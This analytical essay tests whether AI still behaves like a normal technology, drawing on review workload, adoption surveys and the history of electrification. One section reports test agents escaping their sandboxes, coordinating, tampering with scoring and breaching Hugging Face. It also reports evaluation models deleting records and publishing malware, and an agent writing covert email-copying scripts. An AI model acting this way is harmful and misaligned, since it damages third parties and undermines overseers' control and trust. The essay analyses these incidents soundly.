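There is much less evidence about everyone else. Hindustan Times names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as examples of the push to sell autonomous agents to consumers in late 2026. Any owners who leave these agents working while they do something else are not attending to them either. But the sale of these agents doesn't show how many people use them or how long they leave them alone.

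The crane is the wrong comparison for an unattended AI system, and a washing machine may be a better one. If a washing machine floods the kitchen while its owner is out, people usually ask whether it was faulty or badly installed before they blame the owner for not watching it. So even if an unattended agent still resembles a tool, it may not be the kind whose user takes all the responsibility.

### The Hugging Face attack and other incidents

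In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. The Indian Express gives a general account of the attack. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks in separate sandboxes (closed computing environments) and expected them to work independently. Some tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work, and gained access to the internet. Some also tried to interfere with the scoring. Many reached Hugging Face while looking for information to help them complete the tasks or get around the test.

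According to Hindustan Times, the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity about a week later, on 19 July. A person had started the test and set its goal, but the effects went far beyond the task.

Fortune reported in September that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) calls the site a coding forum. OpenAI later disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour.

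Hindustan Times describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all from evaluations the company had connected to the internet by mistake. One model read a user's personal information on somebody else's system after its attempts to abort had failed. Another reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded data and deleted records. A third broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. A fourth uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed.

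In November, OpenAI reported a milder case. An agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI said it was uncertain about the cause.

### Laboratory tests and ordinary use

Most of these incidents happened while companies were testing their models, often on hacking tasks and behind poor safeguards, so one could argue that they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in an essay summarised by The Indian Express, though they revised some of their assumptions after the incidents. They think that companies had not implemented basic controls as well as expected. They also note that the agents were still trying to complete the tasks people had given them, that people could intervene, and that there was little evidence of agents having lasting goals of their own.

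This is a reasonable answer to the claim that humans are losing control of AI, though the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, says "significant loss of control events" are already happening. It is a poor defence of tool-like use, because the test of limits doesn't depend on what an agent wanted. An agent that breaks into another company to finish its task has exceeded the task, even if finishing it was its only aim.

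The poor safeguards also show a difference between agents and cranes. A crane cannot reach beyond its own arm, however careless the site manager is. An agent with internet access has no such physical limit, so how far it can reach depends largely on the permissions and barriers people set up around it.

But the reply is right about frequency. A test that asks a model to hack something can't show how often an agent goes beyond its task when someone asks it to tidy a spreadsheet. Incident counts help a little. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, up from a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 340 in a month, far more than the handful the laboratories disclosed, so most probably came from other sources, unless the count includes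 many reports of the same events. The count does not show the risk per task, though, because reports also rise when more people use agents or when journalists take more interest.

The other figure comes from Anthropic's monitor, which analysed more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents in August and blocked one in 47,000, as Mint reports. That rate is very low, but it amounts to more than 20,000 blocked decisions in a month. Some of these were probably harmless, and the monitor may have missed other decisions that were harmful. The rate also comes from one company's staff working with a monitor, and may not apply to a small firm that has neither Anthropic's expertise nor its monitor.

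The incidents also affect the conclusion that users are responsible. At Hugging Face, holding the user responsible rather than the developer made no practical difference, because OpenAI was both. When a company sells an agent to the public, the developer is no longer the user, and calling the agent a tool tends to favour the company. The lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar told The Indian Express that after a spectacular harm, companies describe the system as autonomous and surprising, but after a mundane one they call it "a mere tool" that an operator misused. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be responsible for harm their agents cause, including during internal tests, so one can defend the crane comparison without blaming the user for everything.

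### For whom the fact still holds

The results differ so much between groups that they are easiest to show in a table. The first row requires no survey data, because an assistant that can only reply to messages passes the tests by design.

| Use in 2026 | Starting | Goals | Attendance | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person questioning a chat assistant that has no access to other software | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
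| A programmer working interactively with one coding agent | Holds | Mostly holds | Depends on the programmer | Probably holds in most sessions; no good rate |
| Staff at an AI company running many agents | Holds for the first agent, less clearly for its subagents | Holds, with broader goals than before | Often fails | Usually holds; exceptions occur |
| An AI company testing agents on hacking tasks | Holds for the test as a whole | Holds | Failed at Hugging Face | Failed in several tests |

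No single entry would be true of all AI. The test of goals comes closest to holding in general, because a person's goals still direct the work in every row, but that isn't enough to conclude that users are responsible. Results may also vary between models in the same kind of use. Hindustan Times reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in which models used social engineering (manipulating people), 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference may partly reflect how often the institute tested each model.

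Whether AI is mostly in tool-like use depends on what one counts. If one counts people, it may well be, since many probably use AI only to ask questions. If one counts hours inside Anthropic or OpenAI, agents now run for much longer than the people who direct them work. Even an accurate average wouldn't settle who is responsible when an unattended agent deletes a customer's records, because responsibility depends on how the owner was using the agent that day.

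## Human review of outputs

An owner who leaves an agent working overnight can still check its output in the morning, before anyone relies on it. This supports an analogy with office software instead of the crane. Offices have long used buggy software and spreadsheets with wrong formulas, and most of those mistakes did limited damage because somebody noticed them in time. If people also check AI output, AI's mistakes should do limited damage too.

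This analogy compares AI to earlier software and office tools, and concludes that people will contain AI's errors about as well as they contained the errors of those tools. Having a human in the loop is not enough to support this conclusion, because that person may notice nothing. The analogy holds only if, in both cases, an accountable person catches errors before they do harm and as fast as the system produces them.

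Accountability gives people a reason to check outputs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. Review also needs to happen before an output is used, because a nurse who discovers a wrong dose after the patient has taken it is too late to contain the error.

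The rate of output is easy to overlook because reviewers of older tools seldom had to worry about it. People typed the letters and wrote the programs, and a colleague could usually read a letter faster than its author had written it. Some older software produced things faster than anyone could read them, such as ten thousand payslips in a night. But a payroll program applies the same rules to everybody, so a clerk who checked a few payslips of each type learned a lot about the rest. An AI system may handle two similar requests differently, so a reviewer who checks one answer learns less about the next.

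### Four kinds of review

The most thorough way to review an AI system's work is for a person to approve each action before the system takes it. An error then does harm only if the person misses it. But the system can work only as fast as the person approves, and someone who approves hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them.

A person can also let the system finish and then check the output, as an editor does with an article. This works if the output has no effect until someone releases it. If an agent deletes the wrong files while preparing a correct report, the harm is done before anyone reviews the report.

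Sampling means checking some outputs and using them to judge the rest. If a proportion p of outputs is faulty and a reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Bodkin and colleagues use this reasoning to plan audits in which AI researchers must explain the work they did with AI. If the researchers would fail a quarter of such audits, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If they would fail only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Sampling is a good way to detect a problem, but it leaves most of the individual errors in place. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a reviewer who checks 90 will find four or five of the faulty ones, and the other 45 or so will be released unless she then holds everything back and checks the rest.

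A person can watch and step in when something looks wrong, like a driving instructor with a second brake pedal. This takes little time per action, but it works only if the person is paying attention at the right moment and can still stop or undo the error.

The time needed to approve each action or check every output grows in proportion to how much the system does. Sampling outputs and interrupting the system take much less time, which makes them attractive as output grows, but they let more errors through.

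### How closely people supervise Claude

The most detailed evidence on which kinds of review people use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions from two sources. The Claude Code data covered whole sessions, but nearly all of them were about programming. The data from the API, through which other firms build Claude into their own products, covered a much wider range of uses, but only as individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic sampled 998,481 of these calls. Its staff could not inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they had Claude estimate how complex each task was and whether a person had any part in it.

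At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default. Users could switch this off, and those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.

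Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions overstate how often users catch errors. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and some came because the user already had enough help. If the same split applies to experienced users, they corrected Claude or gave it missing context in about 3% of turns, and nobody knows how many of the other 97% contained an error.

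On the API, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Anthropic's manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The gap counts against the analogy, since errors are probably more common and harder to spot in complex work. To explain the gap, Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. But only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and people can often fix a reversible error even if they find it late.

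The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic thinks the fall may be because the number of users had doubled, or because people had come back from holiday hobby projects to more limited tasks at work.

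### Deployment overhang

The long turns grew steadily and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model. The company infers that the growth came partly from users learning to trust Claude and giving it more ambitious work, as well as from better models. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

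Anthropic compares its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. But as Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure is how long a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. A fast model might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes, so the comparison can't show how large the overhang is. Someone also still needs to check the work of a model that succeeds half the time.

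If the overhang is real, it complicates the argument that analogies expire because AI improves. People may be reviewing AI's work partly because they are not yet used to leaving it alone. If so, they could stop once they become comfortable with current models, and AI would lose this similarity to past technologies without having improved.

The study covers one company's models over a few months, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering. Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff checked the result later, so it may have both missed and overcounted review. The study's account of the defaults is already out of date. Some products now let a model approve an agent's actions in place of a person, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's own tests.

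If that result holds up in ordinary use, a model may be very good at keeping errors from spreading, but the analogy with earlier software is no longer a reason to expect this. The user is still accountable for the output but has not reviewed it. Earlier software also had automatic checks, such as spell-checkers and test suites, but people wrote those checks and could find out what they covered. Forecasting how well a model will keep errors from spreading requires knowing how many it catches, including the kinds models tend to make.

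### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The officer chose to measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

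The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone, and estimated the gain from AI at about 1.46 times. But reviewers had to review all the additional pull requests, whatever the cause.

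Such an increase can leave reviewers without enough time to check everything properly. Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes a day and needs 12 minutes to check one item properly. She can check 30 items a day, which is everything if her colleagues produce 30. If their output then rises 2.09 times, to about 63 items, checking them all properly would take over twelve hours. In her six hours she can either check 30 of them properly, which is about 48%, or look at every one for less than 6 minutes.

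The 360 and the 12 are made up, but they don't affect the proportions. If a reviewer had just enough time before and output grows k times, either the share she checks or the time she spends on each item falls to 1/k of what it was. A reviewer with time to spare could keep up for longer, while longer items would take more time to check. At this company the number of changed lines per developer rose about 2.4 times, so if review time depends on length, the share checked falls to about 42% of what it was.

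The company's number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, but its pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%, a little over half its former level, which is close to what the calculation predicts. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

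A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, found it good and had nothing to add, but nobody can tell from the records which approvals were careful.

### What flat revert rates show

He and colleagues found no collapse in quality. Developers merged 91% of pull requests at the start of the period and 85% at the end, which the researchers describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The researchers also found that developers did not have to fix AI-written changes more often in the following week or two, after accounting for those developers being busier in general.

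The merge rate is poor evidence that the company never needed the review it lost, because if reviewers become more lenient, they will merge many bad changes and the rate will stay high.

The revert rate is better evidence, but it is a share of a growing total. Reverts per developer rose about 40% while all pull requests rose about 80%, so the rate fell even though developers were undoing more changes. The harm from errors probably depends more on their number than on their share. Reverts also capture only errors that somebody noticed. They miss undiscovered security holes and code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to change next year. He et al. make a similar point, interpreting their results as evidence against "a sudden drop in quality" without ruling out harm that emerges more slowly.

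If errors at this company really do as little harm as before, the reason may be that AI makes fewer of them, that automated reviewers catch them, or that human review never caught many. The company's managers can rely on their own records without knowing which explanation is right, but a bank hoping for the same result needs to know, because the explanation may not apply to banks. None of these explanations matches the analogy, in which accountable people still catch the errors.

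There is some evidence that human review has been useful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. But human reviewers also miss bugs. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is a good argument for adding automated review to human review, but a weak one for replacing human review. The sample of bugs behind these incidents excludes every bug that people caught, and the automated reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs in it.

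### Disappearing or changing form

Some evidence from open-source software suggests that human review is disappearing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Both papers could overstate the problem, because maintainers may read a change without leaving a record.

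Open-source projects never reviewed every change, so figures on human review need a baseline. Bodkin and colleagues studied projects from 224 organisations and compared recent quarters with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common. Among changes with no sign of AI use, the share that a person reviewed stayed at about 80%. Among changes with signs of AI use, it was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. People were still reviewing, but by June 2026 they wrote far fewer comments per thousand lines than in 2024, 36% as many on AI-assisted changes and 46% as many on the others. Comments on the other changes may have fallen because reviewers short of time are skimming everything, or because some of those changes also involved AI that the researchers could not detect.

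The other reading is that people still review AI's work, but differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveys the research and notes that people often steer or supervise an agent without independently inspecting its code. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests attracted about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), some open-source projects now allow AI assistance only if contributors disclose it and a person takes part and is accountable.

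Each reading is probably right about some changes. People may review some AI-written changes more carefully while letting more through without review. But the second reading helps the analogy less than it seems to, because although steering affects what an agent makes, a person who steers it towards the wrong aim will probably also approve the wrong result. Making a named person accountable determines who takes the blame, but it doesn't give that person more time to review. Bodkin and colleagues discuss the extreme case, which the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where someone answers for a system they can neither understand nor control.

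People can still review every output where they limit the rate at which AI produces it. *Pomona* (2026) describes a team at Bloomberg that uses an agent to make small improvements to its code. To control the number of AI-written pull requests, a team member started the agent by hand for each one, and a person had to review every change before merging it. The team accepted 32 of the agent's 39 pull requests. Most of those needed no changes, which might mean either that the agent was good at small jobs or that the reviewers were easily satisfied. At Anthropic the volume was too great for this. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that code review became the bottleneck once AI was writing the code, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company responded by using a team of Claude instances to review it.

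Nearly all of this evidence is about software, which is unusually easy to check because one can run it and see whether it works. Anthropic points out that checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, and expects this could make people slower to trust agents there. Lawyers and doctors may therefore keep reviewing everything for longer than programmers did, but they also have less spare capacity. A lawyer who needs an hour to check a contract can check six in the same 360 minutes, so an AI system that drafts thirteen a day would put her in the same position as the programmers' reviewer with 63.

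## Slow adoption by organizations

A lawyer who can check six contracts a day cannot keep up with thirteen by working harder. Her firm would have to hire more people to check, separate routine contracts from risky ones, or persuade its insurer to accept a lighter check. The analogy between AI and electricity concerns how long such changes to a firm's work take. According to the analogy, AI brings benefits only after organizations rebuild their work, as electricity did, and they rebuild about as slowly for AI as they did for electric motors.

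### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor explain slow adoption with a four-stage model. It splits diffusion into early adoption, when people start to use a product, and adaptation, when organizations, laws and habits change to suit it. In the keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software engineering. His slides on the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay pair each stage with a way to measure it.

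| Stage | Example in software | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Language models improve | Benchmarks |
| Products | Companies build coding tools on the models | Uplift studies, which compare work with and without the tool |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Each team has software made for its own needs | Economic indicators |

Narayanan speculates that if agents could write huge programs without bugs, it might make little sense for billions of people to share one program. Firms might then make their own, and the world might need few software companies.

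He thinks adaptation, the slowest stage, has hardly started even in software engineering. A developer can release a better model at any time, but a hospital that wants to rely on the model must connect it to patient records, give it the doctors' unwritten knowledge, retrain staff, and perhaps wait for a change in the law. He thinks the economy would keep changing even if models stopped improving, because people would still be removing these barriers one by one.

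### How factories changed to electricity

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of the overhead shafts and belts that carried power from a factory's steam engine to its machines. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

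Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Devine points out that keeping the shafts made sense to the owners, who were used to the problems of shafts and belts and had to change only the front end of the system.

During the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Managers could then shut down one department while another kept working, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the coal savings lowered the total cost by less than 1%.

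The large gains came from putting a motor on each machine, which engineers called unit drive. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. With the shafts gone, overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, and there was space for better lighting. Professor F. B. Crocker, summarizing manufacturers' reports in 1901, said that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

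Engineers had a good idea of where the gains were by 1901, yet unit drive became the most common method only around the 1920s. Devine gives several reasons. Separate motors needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor, because machines in a group rarely all work hard at once. Toolmakers still designed machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Many small firms could not get electricity until the utilities reached them. And few manufacturers would scrap equipment that still worked. Paul David put most weight on this last reason, arguing that it was unprofitable to replace "still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*).

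David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for driving factory machines in 1899. According to Devine's figures, that share rose to 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. The 40-year delay cited in the analogy therefore runs from the first motors in the 1880s to the productivity gains of the 1920s, and about half of it came after engineers had worked out how to use the motors.

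### Which causes of the delay carry over

The analogy between electricity and AI works only if some of the causes that delayed electrification also apply to AI. The cause David stressed most, that firms kept their old factories until they wore out, is much weaker for AI, because a firm that already has computers can start using AI without scrapping a building.

Other causes of slow adoption carry over better to AI. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) writes that besides new equipment, a technology with such broad uses requires new skills, forms of organization, kinds of legal property, regulations and habits of mind. He thought these other changes typically take decades. He was writing about computers and used electricity as his model, so his estimate itself rests partly on an analogy.

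Devine finds no redesign comparable to the one that came with electricity when factories moved from water power to steam before 1870. Owners wanted cheaper power that was available in any place and season, and they kept their shafts. Since not every new source of power required factories to rebuild, the analogy needs evidence that AI is like electricity in this respect.

Factories also did not have to do all the rebuilding themselves. Devine reports that in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, although Narayanan says that reorganizing factories "wasn't the job of the electric utility". The utility was selling higher productivity along with the power. If AI companies give their customers similar help, those customers could reorganize faster than factories did for electricity.

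### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the best-known survey of early AI adoption, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives its history. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% had. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18%, mostly because the new question also covers firms that use AI only for tasks like marketing or bookkeeping.

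On the new question, AI use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October. These figures come from a consultancy's copy of the series, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. They are consistent with the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which reports a range of 17% to 20% for December to May.

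The survey question changed again in October, when an executive order led the Census Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The next two surveys put use at 24.2% and 25.0% of firms. In the first of them, the share of firms that did not know whether they used AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. No one has established that the new name caused this rise, but it is safer to end any trend at 4 October.

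Counting firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a hospital chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI over the winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In Willison's chart, which averages six surveys, nearly 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October, compared with 21% of those with five to nine.

Other surveys give much higher figures because they ask different people different questions. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census with a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used it. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune,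 2026) reports the 86% figure for alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, who are probably keener on AI than most owners.

### How much firms gain

Far fewer firms have changed or gained much from AI. Only 15% of the Goldman Sachs alumni said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

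McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

We would expect these results if the gains from AI have to wait for organizations to rebuild, but also if people don't use AI very much. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. If a whole firm used it that much, and AI made those hours a quarter more productive, the firm would gain about 1%. A manager would have trouble noticing a gain that small, and it would not be evidence either way about reorganization.

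To separate the two explanations, we need cases where people use AI heavily but the work around it has stayed the same. Software development comes close. In results MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Writing code got much faster, but deciding what to build, testing it and finding users apparently did not. Those programmers resemble the mill owners who replaced the engine but kept the shafts. Their case is better evidence for the first part of the shared fact than any survey of executives.

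### Reliability

Organizations may also be slow to adopt AI because of problems with the technology itself. Narayanan's team at Princeton wondered whether firms that had little success with AI knew something about its limits that the industry did not. AI users name reliability as their main concern, so the team set out to measure it separately from accuracy.

An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might succeed at the same 70% every time, in which case a firm can hand over those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which is far less useful. The usual accuracy score is 70% in both cases. If its failures were independent, even an agent that succeeds nine times in ten would have only a 28% chance of getting a monthly job right every month for a year (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28).

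The team used about a dozen measures, grouped under four headings. Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still works when its surroundings change slightly. Calibration is whether it can tell afterwards if it succeeded. Operational safety is whether people can recover from its failures, or whether it does something like deleting the main database. The team wants developers to measure these routinely, according to a notice from the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard.

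On two benchmarks, the accuracy of models that three leading companies released over about 24 months rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A ten-point gain would remove two thirds of the failures of an agent that began at 85% reliability, but only a fifth of the failures of one that began at 50%.

Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work without supervision, or handle high-stakes tasks. A firm that wants all three has to wait for more reliable agents. Electric motors took 40 years to spread, but not because they failed at random. If firms are slow to adopt agents mainly because agents are unreliable, the delay has a different cause from electricity's, and better agents could end it. Better agents would help much less if firms are slow because people need years to change jobs,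 contracts and rules.

### Where adoption is fast

Some uses of AI have spread very quickly. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users a few years after its release. But a person can start using it by opening a web page, and nobody else has to change anything. Its growth is a fast case of early adoption, which is consistent with the four stages.

Anthropic is a harder case for the analogy because it is an organization. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company measured this itself, and the figure does not measure how much of the total work Claude did. Still, staff had to change how they worked to reach it, for instance by handing much of the code review to Claude. They seem to have reorganized a central part of the company's work in little more than a year.

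Other firms can't necessarily do the same. Anthropic makes the tool, employs people who know it unusually well, and does work that suits it. General Electric was in a similar position with electricity. It sold motors, and Devine thinks its Schenectady plant, which was running 43 of them in 1892, was probably the first large factory to give each group of machines its own motor. Most other factories were still using steam a decade later. Anthropic's speed shows that not every organization that uses AI rebuilds slowly, so the claim should exclude firms like it. But it is weak evidence of when an insurance company will catch up.

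Firms that already use AI are also using it more intensively. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from December 2026, reports that requests to its most capable models grew 3.5 times per active business user between April and November, while all requests grew 1.4 times. Across 19 kinds of department, use grew somewhat faster where a new model had improved more on relevant tasks. The correlation was 0.34, which could easily be chance with so few departments. If it is real, better models speed up adoption a little. But a department may make thousands of requests and still be organized exactly as it was.

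### Extrapolating from the Census figures

One could try to use the Census series to estimate when AI will have spread through the economy. New technologies often spread along a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. If p is the share of firms using AI, the odds p/(1 − p) on this curve grow by the same factor in every period of the same length.

About 18% of firms used AI in November 2025, which gives odds of 0.18/0.82 ≈ 0.220. In July 2026 it was about 22%, with odds of 0.22/0.78 ≈ 0.282. The odds therefore grew by a factor of about 1.285 in eight months. When half of firms use AI, the odds are 1, so the number of months after July 2026 is

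t = 8 × ln(1/0.282) / ln(1.285) ≈ 40.

That is around the end of 2029. At a constant rate of four points every eight months, the remaining 28 points would instead take 56 months, until early 2031.

Both dates are sensitive to small changes in the data. With the more exact figure of 17.3% for November and the newer figure of 24.6% for October, the logistic curve reaches half at the end of 2028 and the straight line in late 2029. Three months of new data and some rounding moved the dates forward by about a year or more. The logistic curve also assumes that nearly every firm will eventually use AI, which two data points cannot show.

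Firms' own forecasts do better over short periods. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that in late 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. A Federal Reserve note (2026) found a similar match for the first half of 2025. In 2023, though, firms expected use to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. These six-month forecasts can't show how widely firms will use AI in 2029.

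A more serious problem is that even a perfect forecast of this series would not show when organizations will have rebuilt their work around AI, which is the date the analogy depends on. Under the Census question, a firm counts as a user if someone there used AI for any business function in the last two weeks. A firm where an accountant asked a chatbot to tidy up a letter therefore counts the same as one that has redesigned every job around agents.

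Other measures give very different dates. If the share of large firms scaling up agents keeps rising by 13 points a year, as it did in McKinsey's survey, it will pass half around the middle of 2027. The share reporting an effect on earnings did not rise, so on the same straight-line projection it would never reach half. The Goldman Sachs figure for full integration is closer to what we want to measure, but it depends on how each owner defines "fully integrated", and the businesses are not typical.

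Manufacturers likewise used electricity before they rebuilt their factories around it. In an 1895 survey asking about electricity use in the last two weeks, the Taftville mill would have counted as a user, even though 1,200 looms there still ran off the old shafts.

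## Whether a fact that holds now can be expected to last

A visitor to the Taftville mill in 1895 could see that the looms ran off the old shafts. To judge whether they still would in 1915, she would have had to know why the owners kept the shafts and how long that reason would last. The same applies to forecasts about AI. People may set the goals of AI systems in 2026, and organizations may be slow to reorganize their work, but concluding that both will still be true in 2035 is a further induction, which on Norton's theory needs its own warranting fact.

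A long record is not enough to show that a fact will last. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, which Norton quotes in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, a man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The chicken's record of breakfasts was as unbroken as our record of sunrises. But as the philosopher Elliott Sober points out, we expect tomorrow's sunrise because we have a well-confirmed theory of how planets move. The chicken's breakfast depended on what the man wanted, and the record of breakfasts carried no information about that.

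### The regress objection

If a forecast needs a warranting fact, that fact needs support too. The support will usually come from another inductive inference, which needs its own warranting fact, and so on. Worrall and Kelly both raised this objection against Norton in 2010. Worrall argued that the chain must stop somewhere but can't stop at plain observations, because observations concern particular things while some of the warranting facts are general. Kelly asked how induction could ever begin, since before their first induction people knew only what they had observed and what they could deduce from it, and so lacked the more general fact needed to warrant it.

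Norton accepts that his 2003 paper did not answer this well. He later replied that scientists may begin by assuming the warranting fact as a hypothesis, but they must then find support for it or give up the inference.

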